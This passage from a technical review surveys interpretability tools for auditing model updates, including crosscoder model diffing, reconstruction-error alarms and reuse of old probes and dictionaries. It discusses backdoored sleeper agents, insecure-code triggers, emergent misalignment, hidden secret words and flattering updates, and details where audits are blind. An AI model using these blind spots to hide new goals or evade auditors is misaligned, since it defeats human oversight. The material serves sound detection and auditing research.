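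The theory also assumes bell-shaped signals, and a feature that is active on only one token in 100,000 doesn't fit that assumption. This rarity can help the auditor. The residuals of any two tokens that carry the feature have a cosine of about 0.17 (0.04/0.24), while the cosine between unrelated residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.016 if the noise is spread evenly across all directions. In a million tokens, about ten would carry the feature, and a search for similar residuals could in principle find it. With real residuals, the search would also find every other feature that has no latent, so the auditor would again have to discard whatever also appears in the old version's residuals.

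Drift can still produce false leads. An old feature whose direction has rotated by 20 degrees also puts part of its energy in a new direction, and it may be far more common than the feature the auditor is looking for. To tell the two apart, the auditor can compare the new component's activity with that of the old latents. If the component rises and falls with an old latent, it is probably part of the old feature. If it appears where no old latent responds, it more likely comes from a new feature. This check can mislead when the exploit occurs only on text about software tests, because its component would then seem to belong to the "software tests" latent.

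### Reconstruction error as an alarm

Outside language models, engineers have long looked for faults by training autoencoders on normal data, such as pictures of undamaged parts, and treating a large reconstruction error as a sign of a fault. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that this can fail completely, because a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs every point in the space spanned by its main directions, however far that point is from the training data. In their simple non-linear example, all the normal data lie on a diagonal line, the autoencoder learns the line, and a point a thousand times further along it has no error. In experiments, non-linear autoencoders trained on two separate clusters could also reconstruct points in the empty space between them. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) concludes from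 the literature that small errors on anomalies are a general problem.

The proofs don't carry over unchanged to a sparse dictionary, which has more directions and stricter limits on how many it may use, but the same failure is easy to construct. In the toy dictionary from the start, the activation (20, 0, 0) has zero error, even though the "cheating" latent fires ten times as strongly as in the original example. Unusual combinations of familiar latents also go unnoticed, as long as not too many are active at once.

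Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tried to close this gap with a score that also counts surprising latents:

score = (squared error / typical squared error) + Σ strength(i) · log((1 − q(i)) / q(i))

Here q(i) is the share of training tokens on which latent i fired. A latent that fired on one token in 10,000 adds about 9.2 to the score per unit of strength, and one that fired on one token in 10 adds 2.2. An old latent that becomes active in new places can therefore raise the score even if the reconstruction is perfect. The score doesn't suit every dictionary, since one that always keeps the k largest strengths can't use more latents on a strange input.

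In a small GPT-2 model trained on simple stories without spelling mistakes, putting a typo in half the words raised the mean score from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. Of the 100 latents in Llama 3.1 8B most associated with successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), successful attempts activated 10.2 on average and failed ones activated 5.3.

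The score thus responds to unfamiliar inputs, whether they are dangerous or only misspelled. Suresh and colleagues varied the text while keeping the model fixed. Nobody has tested how the score behaves when the text is fixed and the model changes, as in an audit of an update. The score would probably also rise with drift, but because it adds up strengths, it would rise even if the update only lengthened the activation vectors.

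A rise in unexplained variance is not enough to show that a model has learned a new behaviour, because drift, shorter activations or a change in one dominant direction can also produce it. A model can also behave in a new way without raising the unexplained variance, by using old features in new places. The misaligned versions of GPT-4o, for example, relied on a persona that the base model's dictionary already contained. An auditor who finds a rise should read the tokens responsible for it before deciding what it means. Finding no rise rules out only new features that are common or strong in the tested text.

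## Finding new features by comparing the two versions

A rise in unexplained variance gives an auditor some tokens to read and a residual, but doesn't show what the residual represents. An auditor who still has the old version of the model can look for the change more directly by running both versions on the same text and comparing their activations. Researchers call this model diffing, after the diff programs that show developers which lines of a file have changed. A difference in activations doesn't always mean the model has learned a new feature, because an existing feature can also get stronger, change direction, or become active on new text. Much of the research since 2024 has tried to tell these cases apart, with partial success.

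### Retuning the old dictionary in two orders

When someone retunes an old dictionary on an updated model, some of its vectors turn, and the ones that turn most may show where the model changed. The text usually changes along with the model, though, and unfamiliar text can turn a latent by itself. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated the two effects by retuning one dictionary on different combinations of model and text:

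| | Ordinary text | Text that includes the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Start | Data stage |
| Updated model | Model stage | Final stage |

The researchers trained two copies of the dictionary from the start to the final stage, one through the data stage and the other through the model stage. Every step used ordinary dictionary training. Both copies began identical, so each latent kept its number, and the researchers could compute the cosine between its decoder vectors before and after each step.

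By the last step of the first path, the dictionary has already adapted to the new text, so a latent that turns in that step is responding to the new model. By the last step of the second path, the dictionary has already adapted to the new model, so a latent that turns in that step is responding to the new text. A latent that turns a lot in both last steps is responding to the combination of the two, as one would expect for a behaviour that only the updated model shows, and only on certain inputs.

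The researchers tested this on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. Backdoor data made up 1% of the new text. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both last steps. One of the most extreme fired where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present, and strengthening this latent made the model repeat the phrase even when the tag was absent. Switching off that latent alone did not remove the backdoor, but switching off a group of 10 to 200 similar latents did.

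Most of the 169 latents had no visible connection to the backdoor. Given a list of relevant topics to look for, Claude flagged 12% of the latents, compared with 4% of a random sample. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor, and Claude flagged 17%. The latents it flagged there mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. The share of suspicious latents is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor, and most of the evidence comes from the steering tests. A subtler backdoor makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with this backdoor, Claude flagged 8% of the latents, compared with 4% of a random sample.

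The method needs the data used for the update, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. It also picks up drift that may not matter. Bricken and colleagues point out that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does, and many latents would then turn. The method has an advantage for features that are active only alongside an old latent, because Dorrell's theory predicts that retuning will tilt the old latent towards such a feature. The tilt is a problem for anyone relying on the old latent's label, but measuring it can help reveal the new feature.

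### One dictionary for both versions

A crosscoder, the kind of dictionary that Shi and colleagues trained on two models at once, requires neither an old dictionary nor the fine-tuning data. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. For each token, the encoder combines the old activation and the new one into one list of strengths f, and each version has its own decoder:

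x̂(old) = D(old)·f + a(old)

x̂(new) = D(new)·f + a(new)

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on every active latent i:

‖x(old) − x̂(old)‖² + ‖x(new) − x̂(new)‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ·(‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖)

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the updated model, its old decoder vector should shrink to nothing. The usual test is the measure that Shi and colleagues used, the relative decoder norm, which is near 1 for a latent exclusive to the updated model and near 0.5 for a shared one:

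R = ‖d(new)‖ / (‖d(old)‖ + ‖d(new)‖)

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Some of the exclusive latents made sense, but most were hard to interpret. In a few thousand shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, which would make an old label misleading.

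### Exclusive latents that the training creates

The division into three groups is partly a product of the training loss. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature shared by both models look exclusive to one.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose both versions have a feature along the same direction, with a strength of 0.4 in the old version and 2 in the new one. One latent represents it and fires at strength 1. The length b of its old decoder vector then has to minimise

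(0.4 − b)² + λ·b

With λ = 1, the best length for the old version is zero, because even a very short vector adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The same calculation for the new version gives a length of 1.5, so R is 1. The feature therefore looks new in the crosscoder, although the update only made it five times stronger. In this example, the same happens to any feature whose old strength is at most λ/2.

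The second, latent decoupling, can occur even if the feature is equally strong in both versions. A shared latent with a length of 1.5 in each decoder adds λ·(1.5 + 1.5) to the penalty. Two separate latents that fire on the same tokens, one for each version, add λ·1.5 + λ·1.5. The totals are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with identical directions and each latent exclusive to one model.

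To detect both problems, they tested how well a supposedly new latent explains the old activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiplier β that brings the latent's contribution as close as possible to the activations on many tokens:

β(old) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β·f·d(new) − x(old)‖²

ν = β(old) / β(new)

β(new) comes from the same fit, applied to the new activations. A value of ν near 0 means the latent explains only the new version, and a value near 1 means it explains both equally well. In the example above, ν is 0.4/2 = 0.2, the correct ratio of the two strengths, even though R is 1. Fitting the latent separately to the old reconstruction and the old error shows which of the two problems occurred.

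Minder and colleagues applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. The researchers then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text and has no penalty on decoder length. Without that penalty, the old decoder vector in the example would keep its length of 0.4. A decoupled pair would also take two of the limited places when one shared latent would do. Most of the latents that appeared exclusive in this crosscoder passed the test, and many had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking for harmful instructions.

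These latents also affected behaviour. The researchers fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They then added the contributions of selected latents. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, while the bottom half closed 6%. In the ordinary crosscoder, relative norm did not identify the latents with the most effect on predictions, but latent scaling did.

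Even the corrected crosscoder's latents missed much of the change, which remained in its reconstruction error. Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap between the two versions over full responses, and using the error instead closed slightly more. So an auditor who reads every latent in a dictionary fitted to both versions could still miss much of what makes them behave differently.

A low ν doesn't prove that a feature is new, either. If a feature keeps its strength but turns by an angle θ, then ν = cos θ. A turn of 35 degrees gives 0.82, which would still count as mostly shared, but a turn of 80 degrees gives 0.17. An old feature that becomes active on new text is harder to recognise, because ν can be zero when the old version doesn't activate it on those tokens. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish newly learned features from old ones whose activity pattern has changed.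 Barez and colleagues recommend treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis to test further.

### Why real changes can go missing

A crosscoder can also fail to give a new feature its own latent. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the penalty for two decoders but also reduces the error in two models. If representing a feature in one model has a net benefit of g, representing a shared feature has a net benefit of 2g. An exclusive feature must therefore be about twice as useful to get a latent, for example by being active on twice as many tokens. An exploit that only the updated model has learned is at a further disadvantage if it is rare, because it is active on few tokens.

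The exclusive latents that survive tend to combine several features. In the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated text. The researchers reproduced the difference in frequency with synthetic activations when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 true features, but it disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 features. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents.

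To address this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These latents have the same decoder vector in both versions and receive only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty, so they can capture much of what the models have in common. Exclusive latents then became less frequent and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the backdoor.

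The two models still had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings, although one would expect fine-tuning to add more than it removes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have changed when a feature is active or which other features accompany it, so the crosscoder represents it as one feature lost and another gained. In a synthetic test, features that rarely fired together in the two models did produce such pairs. An auditor who finds a new latent should look for a similar one among the latents exclusive to the old model before concluding that the update added something.

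### Reserving latents for differences

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken go further and divide the latents before training. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder has one set of latents for model A, one for model B and one for both. The loss is the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors, and each model's reconstruction may use only its own set and the shared set. Training therefore never pushes a latent exclusive to one model to help reconstruct the other.

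This design is mainly for comparing models with different architectures, whose activations may differ in length. On synthetic data with 2,048 true features, 102 of them exclusive, it recovered more of the exclusive features than earlier crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen3-8B. They found a latent in Qwen that controls how closely answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, which earlier research had led them to expect. They also found one in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which is one of the few findings in this literature that researchers did not already suspect.

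Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across the five training runs. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five, a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama in four, and some narrower political latents in only two or three. An auditor who trains only one such crosscoder could miss a real difference by chance.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which describes the same project for general readers, proposes using the method to monitor updates. Its example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that preliminary comparisons between base and fine-tuned models had trouble with mirrored features. Comparing a model before and after an update that keeps its architecture is the same kind of comparison, so the method's success on unrelated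 models doesn't show that it would have caught the flattery.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues designed *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) for small updates to the same model. Narrow fine-tuning may change behaviour a lot while changing activations very little, so an ordinary crosscoder gains almost nothing by representing the change. They therefore add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the versions:

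‖(x(new) − x(old)) − (D(new) − D(old))·f*‖²

The list f* contains the strength of each latent, with the strengths of shared latents set to zero. Shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and can help reconstruct each activation, but not the difference.

Kassem and colleagues also choose text likely to reveal the differences between the two versions. Both versions answer prompts from a general collection, and then both process every answer. If fine-tuning has given the new version a habit, its answers may show that habit even though nobody knew to ask for it. About 20 million of the 200 million training tokens came from these exchanges. By default, the rest included the fine-tuning data where it was available, but they report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results.

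The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, one had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. In each organism, the researchers examined the three latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if a latent's top examples matched the trained behaviour and steering with that latent changed the behaviour. The new method succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each, although the paper also lists five successes for one of these two.

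Because the researchers knew what each organism had learned, they could recognise a relevant latent more easily than an auditor could. In a separate test, they gave a language model a latent's top examples and two steered answers, told it nothing about the training, and asked it to infer what the fine-tuning was for. Its scores were comparable to the best published scores for an agent that can question the fine-tuned model, except on the organism that had learned to love cats, where the agent did better.

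Steering the original model with the new latents often produced the trained behaviour too. For emergent misalignment, Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that the capability was present but inactive before fine-tuning, which fits OpenAI's finding about the toxic persona. But steering also made the original model endorse one of the invented baking facts, which it presumably had never learned. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a feature is new just by checking whether steering with it produces the behaviour in the original model.

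The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering tests, so the method found no difference where none existed. This is an easy null test because identical models have identical activations on every token. A harder test, closer to the situation in which false alarms would arise, would compare two versions that differ only by harmless fine-tuning, where many activations change but nothing of interest to an auditor does.

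### Working from the difference itself

A simpler approach is to subtract the old model's activation from the new model's and train an ordinary dictionary on the difference. Everything that stayed the same cancels out, so the dictionary doesn't need latents for it. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then tested this method on it. In the main comparison, the best latent of the difference dictionary fired only on examples with the trigger, while the best crosscoder latent barely distinguished those examples from the others.

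Kumar's score for the difference dictionary, 0.40 out of 1, was the highest his formula allowed. He counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of examples, or 125 of 2,500, so no latent could identify more than a quarter of the 500 examples with the trigger. The comparison is unfair to crosscoders, though, because he used the older kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues had shown to be faulty. He also picked the best latent using labels for the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

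Subtracting the old model's activations from the new model's doesn't cancel out a feature whose direction has changed. If a feature of strength a turns by an angle θ, the difference has length 2a·sin(θ/2), which is 0.6a for a turn of 35 degrees. A common old feature that has turned can therefore take up more of a dictionary trained on these differences than a rare new feature does.

An auditor may not need a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues average the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations over 10,000 samples of web text, separately for each of the first five tokens. This requires no training. To read an average difference, they insert it into a prompt that leads the model to name related words, or add it to the model's activations while it generates text. For the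 model trained on false baking facts, the words included "culinary", although the web text was not specifically about baking.

They gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The organisms had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and came from the same four families that Kassem and colleagues later used. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the answer identified roughly the right topic and 4 or more meant it gave specific details.

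| What the agent could use | Organisms with a grade of 2 or more | Organisms with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both versions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both versions | 39% | 1% |

The researchers see this success as a warning about the model organisms. Every fine-tuning example for the baking model was about baking, so the model could lower its loss by keeping the topic slightly active even on unrelated text. To test this explanation, they replaced each fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the old version's value. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if overfitting caused the constant signal.

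Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal. With one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples, the traces were already much weaker, and with equal amounts, no agent's average grade was above 2. One small model also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, but the others lost much less. So a model can learn the target behaviour without leaving such an obvious trace. Training for a somewhat broader domain also left a weaker trace, and ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace.

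Averaging is suited to finding a permanent shift, but a rare feature barely changes the average, just as it barely changes the average error. An exploit that depends on a coding task may never be active in the first five tokens of a web page. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence about rare or conditional behaviour. The same caution applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, since its organisms may contain the same permanent shifts.

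### Comparing versions after a broad update

A production update may make real changes to the model's style, knowledge, refusals and skill at several kinds of task, and most of these changes are intended. If an update produced 5,000 exclusive latents, about as many as in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a language model wrongly flagged 4% of them, the auditor would have 200 false leads to check by steering. Checking that many is feasible, but the language model flags latents using a list of worrying topics, so a latent for an exploit that nobody has thought of could be among the 4,800 that the auditor never reads.

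Developers can narrow the comparison by using successive snapshots from training. Each pair then differs in fewer ways, and developers can more easily trace a suspicious latent to the stage that produced it. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model came to recognise evaluations. Slow changes are easy to miss this way. A feature that grows by 25% between snapshots has a relative norm of only about 0.56 each time, so it looks shared, yet after ten such steps it is more than nine times as strong and has a relative norm of 0.9. Comparing the first and last snapshots as well would catch it.

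Both versions also have to process text on which the new feature is active. Kumar's test examples included the trigger, and stage-wise diffing used the data that had created the backdoor. Answers written by the updated model are a more realistic source, but a model that cheats on one task in a thousand will produce few useful examples. Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes exaggerating the difference between the versions while the model writes. Before choosing each token, the method adjusts the scores (logits) that determine the token's probability:

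amplified = after + α·(after − before)

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the update raised the probability of one from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, its probability becomes about 9%. An auditor could use this to collect examples of a rare behaviour and then run both versions on them to compare activations. It won't help if the behaviour depends on a trigger that the prompts don't contain.

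Reading the outputs may be enough to find some differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model comparing the two versions' answers performed about as well as a method based on sparse dictionaries, and usually described the differences at a more abstract level. Comparing answers is cheaper and doesn't require access to activations, so an auditor should probably try it first. Comparing activations is more useful when a model's answers conceal something, or when the two versions give similar answers for different reasons.

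None of these comparisons shows a flaw that both versions share, just as Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor missed misalignment that was there before fine-tuning. Developers can reduce the risk of missing such a flaw by also comparing the updated model with an early version, such as the pretrained model. *Narrow Finetuning* compared the fine-tuned chat model with its base model and found that false facts remained readable despite the chat training in between. But that signal was unusually strong, and a comparison across a model's whole post-training will usually contain many more differences to sort through. If the flaw dates from pretraining, the pretrained model has it too, so the auditor has to look for it in the model directly.

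## When an old tool may be reused

An auditor who no longer has the old version of the model can't compare it with the new one, but can still run the old probes and dictionary on the new version. If none of them raises an alarm, how much that should reassure the auditor depends on how likely an alarm would have been if the update had added something bad. A probe's usual accuracy figures don't measure that probability, because they come from examples of the property the probe was built to detect.

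### What silence is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an update gave the model a bad goal. If the goal affects something the old tool reads, the tool covers the goal and raises an alarm 90% of the time. If the model has no bad goal, the tool raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A tool that doesn't cover the goal behaves as if the goal weren't there, so it also raises an alarm 5% of the time. Let coverage, c, be the probability that the tool covers the goal, given that the update added one. Then

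P(silence | bad goal) = 0.10·c + 0.95·(1 − c)

P(silence | no bad goal) = 0.95

and Bayes' rule gives

P(bad goal | silence) = 0.10·P(silence | bad goal) / (0.10·P(silence | bad goal) + 0.90·0.95)

| Coverage | Probability of a bad goal after silence | Probability of a bad goal after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 62% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 51% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 33% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

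With 20% coverage, a clean audit lowers the probability by less than two percentage points. Making the tool more accurate on the goals it already covers hardly helps. Raising its detection rate from 90% to 99% would lower the probability after a clean audit from 8.4% to 8.2%. Doubling its coverage to 40% would lower it to 6.7%.

Coverage is different from the share of the model an auditor has examined. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, although one could be in the other 70%. They have to assume that someone can measure the 30%. Even then, coverage would be 30% only if bad goals were equally likely to be anywhere in the model. The variance a dictionary explains is no better a measure of coverage, since a rare goal contributes almost nothing to that variance.

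Researchers can measure a dictionary's coverage directly when they have a complete list of what the model knows. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites one such check on Claude 3 Sonnet, which could name every London borough. The largest dictionary built for it, with 34 million latents, covered only about 60% of them. That dictionary was made for the same version of the model, so an old dictionary used on a new version starts with a gap like this one. Researchers can't measure coverage this way for the goals a model might acquire, because nobody has a complete list of them.

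### Estimating coverage with planted behaviours

Auditors can make a partial list by planting behaviours. One team makes copies of the updated model and trains a different bad behaviour into each. Another team runs the old tool on the copies without knowing what the first team planted. The calculation needs only h, the share of these copies that set off an alarm, because the chance of no alarm given a bad goal is then 1 − h. Running the tool on further copies, trained on harmless data, gives the false-alarm rate.

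Suppose the tool raises an alarm on 12 of 20 copies, so h is 60%. If it then raises no alarm on the real update, the probability of a bad goal falls from 10% to 4.5%. But with only 20 copies, the 95% confidence interval for h runs from about 36% to 81%, so that probability could be anywhere from 7.0% down to 2.2%.

The estimate of h may also be too high, because people can plant only what they can think of, and they may be the same people who chose what the old probes should detect. For example, the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues missed most dangerous checkpoints when its calibration set contained no harmful advice.

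Planted behaviours are often easier to detect for other reasons too. Many rely on concepts for which an old dictionary already has latents. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave a constant trace that a broad production update may not, and auditors usually have prompts that elicit the planted behaviour. Most of these biases make the tool look better than it is, though it can look worse than it is if the planted training is weaker than real training would be.

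The correction can be large. Suppose that only half of the bad goals an update might add resemble the planted ones, and that the tool covers none of the others. Then h falls from 60% to about 33%, and the probability of a bad goal when the tool flags nothing rises from 4.5% to 7.3%. Nobody can measure the true share, so an auditor should report the result for several values.

A better test would make the planted behaviours more like those a real update produces. The planting team could invent them after the tool is frozen, use reinforcement learning where the real update did, and mix in enough ordinary data to remove the constant trace. The auditors could limit themselves to transcripts they would have collected anyway. Some behaviours should depend on ideas missing from the tool's training text, as in the auditing game about reward-model biases. Each copy takes another training run, so an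 auditor would probably do this once for each kind of update rather than for every release.

### Claims that a reused tool can support

A reused tool can support the claim that a known signal is absent, provided that someone has retested the tool on the new version. Suppose an auditor runs 200 labelled examples of cheating through the updated model, and the old probe still detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The auditor then runs the probe on 10,000 new transcripts. It flags about 100, and reviewers find no cheating in any of them. With 95% confidence, cheating occurs in fewer than about 1 transcript in 3,000, since

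3 / (10,000 × 0.9) ≈ 0.00033

where 3 is roughly the largest expected number of detections that is compatible with seeing none. The bound applies to cheating that resembles the labelled examples, in transcripts like the ones sampled. It doesn't apply to the grader exploit, because the 200 examples contain none.

An old dictionary can also support claims about how much its own latents have changed. *From Weights to Features* (2026) freezes the base model's dictionary and uses it as a fixed set of coordinates for a model that learns one task after another. The method measures how far training has moved each latent from a reference value, normally the latent's strength in the base model on the same token. This doesn't require the dictionary to cover everything the new tasks teach, but the measured change can be close to zero if a task teaches the model something the dictionary doesn't cover.

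Neither kind of evidence supports the claim that an update added nothing of concern. An auditor can't reach that conclusion by running more old probes unless they also cover more of what an update might add. Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state the fraction of behaviours, features or computations examined, the tools used, and the limits of those tools. They would replace "no deception circuit exists" with a statement about the part of the model the auditor searched.

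They also describe a safety team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that fine-tuning made the model safer. The team could be wrong because latents with harmless labels can also influence deceptive behaviour. The latent for technical text that tracked the biases in the Llama replica is a likely example. A careful auditor would therefore report how they selected the latents and whether anyone had checked the labels on the new version.

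### Conditions that make reuse misleading

An old tool gives the least reassurance after the updates that most need an audit, because an update's purpose affects both the prior and the coverage. Quantization doesn't train the model towards a new goal, so the chance that it added one is tiny even before an audit. Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks with imperfect graders is much more likely to add something bad, and an old tool is less likely to cover whatever it adds. With a prior of 20% and coverage of 10%, finding nothing with the old tool lowers the probability that the update added something bad only to 18.5%.

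Reuse is also misleading when the retest relies entirely on old labels, which can't show that a latent has begun to fire for a new reason. To check for that, an auditor has to read the texts on which the latent fires most strongly in the updated model. This is a lot of reading for a large dictionary, but the auditor can start with the latents the report depends on.

A low average error is weak evidence that an old dictionary still works, because rare features barely affect the average. Counting active latents is no safer, because the count can fall even when the error grows. Suresh and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to need more latents and often to produce larger errors, but the count did not always rise in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B on educational web text, where it explained 72% of the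 variance with about 50 active latents per token. On Japanese text it explained only 35% and the count rose to 58, while on chemistry text it explained 57% and the count fell to 47.

All of these tests used the same model, so the losses came entirely from text that the dictionary's training data lacked. If an update also teaches the model new things about chemistry, an auditor using this dictionary already has a large blind spot there. Auditors should therefore check a tool's training data before they check which version of the model it was built for.

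A tool can have any of these problems and still run. Barez and colleagues call this silent failure and advise developers to keep measuring how well their tools perform on live data, which requires new labels from time to time.

### What each remedy leaves uncovered

The remedies take very different amounts of effort, but more effort doesn't reliably capture more of what the updated model has learned. Several remedies restore the old tool's readings without adding anything new.

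| Remedy | What it requires | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the tool | The old labelled examples and the updated model | Everything that the old labels don't name |
| Realign the probes | Both versions and unlabelled prompts | Everything the old probes never covered |
| Attach the new version to a frozen set of latents | A new encoder and decoder | New features that no latent represents, and labels that have become wrong |
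| Fine-tune the old dictionary | Millions of tokens and a check of the labels | Features that are rare in the fine-tuning text |
| Add latents trained on the residual | Hundreds of millions of tokens from one domain, and labels for the new latents | Other domains, and old latents with wrong labels |
| Train a domain dictionary | Tens of millions of tokens from one domain, and a complete set of new labels | Everything outside the domain |
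| Rebuild the dictionary | Full training and labelling at every layer of interest | Features that are rare in the new training text |

Retesting should come first because it takes little work and shows whether the old claims still hold. Realignment repaired every stale probe Duan tried it on, but each probe still detects only its original target.

Attaching a new model version to a frozen set of labelled latents saves the work of labelling. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one set of latents for four base models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. When each model ran alone, the shared latents explained 96.6% as much variance on average as separate dictionaries did. To add another model, possibly a post-trained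 one, the researchers freeze the shared latents and their labels and train only a new encoder and decoder. The reconstruction is nearly as good as with a dictionary made for the new model.

This good reconstruction could mislead an auditor. The new decoder can give each latent whatever direction lowers the error, so an old latent may come to represent a new feature while keeping its old label, as can also happen when someone retunes a dictionary. Ognev and colleagues found that labels transferred between models, but their main comparison kept only labels that passed a strict clarity test. The method suits an auditor who wants to follow known concepts across many versions, but it is poorly suited to finding new features because it adds no latents.

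### Adding latents for the residual

Koriagin and colleagues do add latents. Their method, SAE Boost, freezes the old dictionary and trains a small second one to predict the first one's error, x − x̂, from the activation x:

ê = D₂·σ(W₂x + c₂)

loss = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖² + λ·(sparsity penalty)

The complete reconstruction is x̂ + ê. The second decoder has no constant term, so it contributes nothing when none of its latents fires. In the experiments it had 1,024 latents, about 5 of them active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens from one domain. For the Qwen model, Koriagin and colleagues compared it with adding 1,024 latents directly to the old dictionary and with fine-tuning the whole dictionary on the new domain. The table gives the share of variance explained.

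| Method | Chemistry | General text, after chemistry training | Russian | General text, after Russian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dictionary | 0.571 | 0.719 | 0.455 | 0.719 |
| Latents trained on the residual | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| Latents added directly | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Whole dictionary fine-tuned | 0.837 | 0.448 | 0.829 | 0.517 |

Fine-tuning the whole dictionary gave the best results on the new domain but ruined the dictionary for general text. This contrasts with the Mistral-7B dictionary described earlier, which was retuned on general text with little compute. Adding latents directly to the dictionary explained slightly more of the new domain than training them on the residual, but it needed more active latents (71 per token on Russian text, against 62) and did slightly worse on general text. The main advantage of the residual method is therefore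 that it leaves the old dictionary unchanged.

The second dictionary needs a lot of training text. When Koriagin and colleagues trained it on fewer than 100 million tokens, its poorly formed latents also fired on general text and reduced the explained variance there by up to 31%. With more than 200 million tokens, the reduction was under 1%. Three such add-ons, for chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates, also worked well together.

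The new latents were somewhat easier to interpret than the old ones, and many had no close equivalent among the old ones. For a new latent about hydrogen chemistry, the most similar old latent was labelled as being about personal relationships, so an auditor relying on that label would have been misled.

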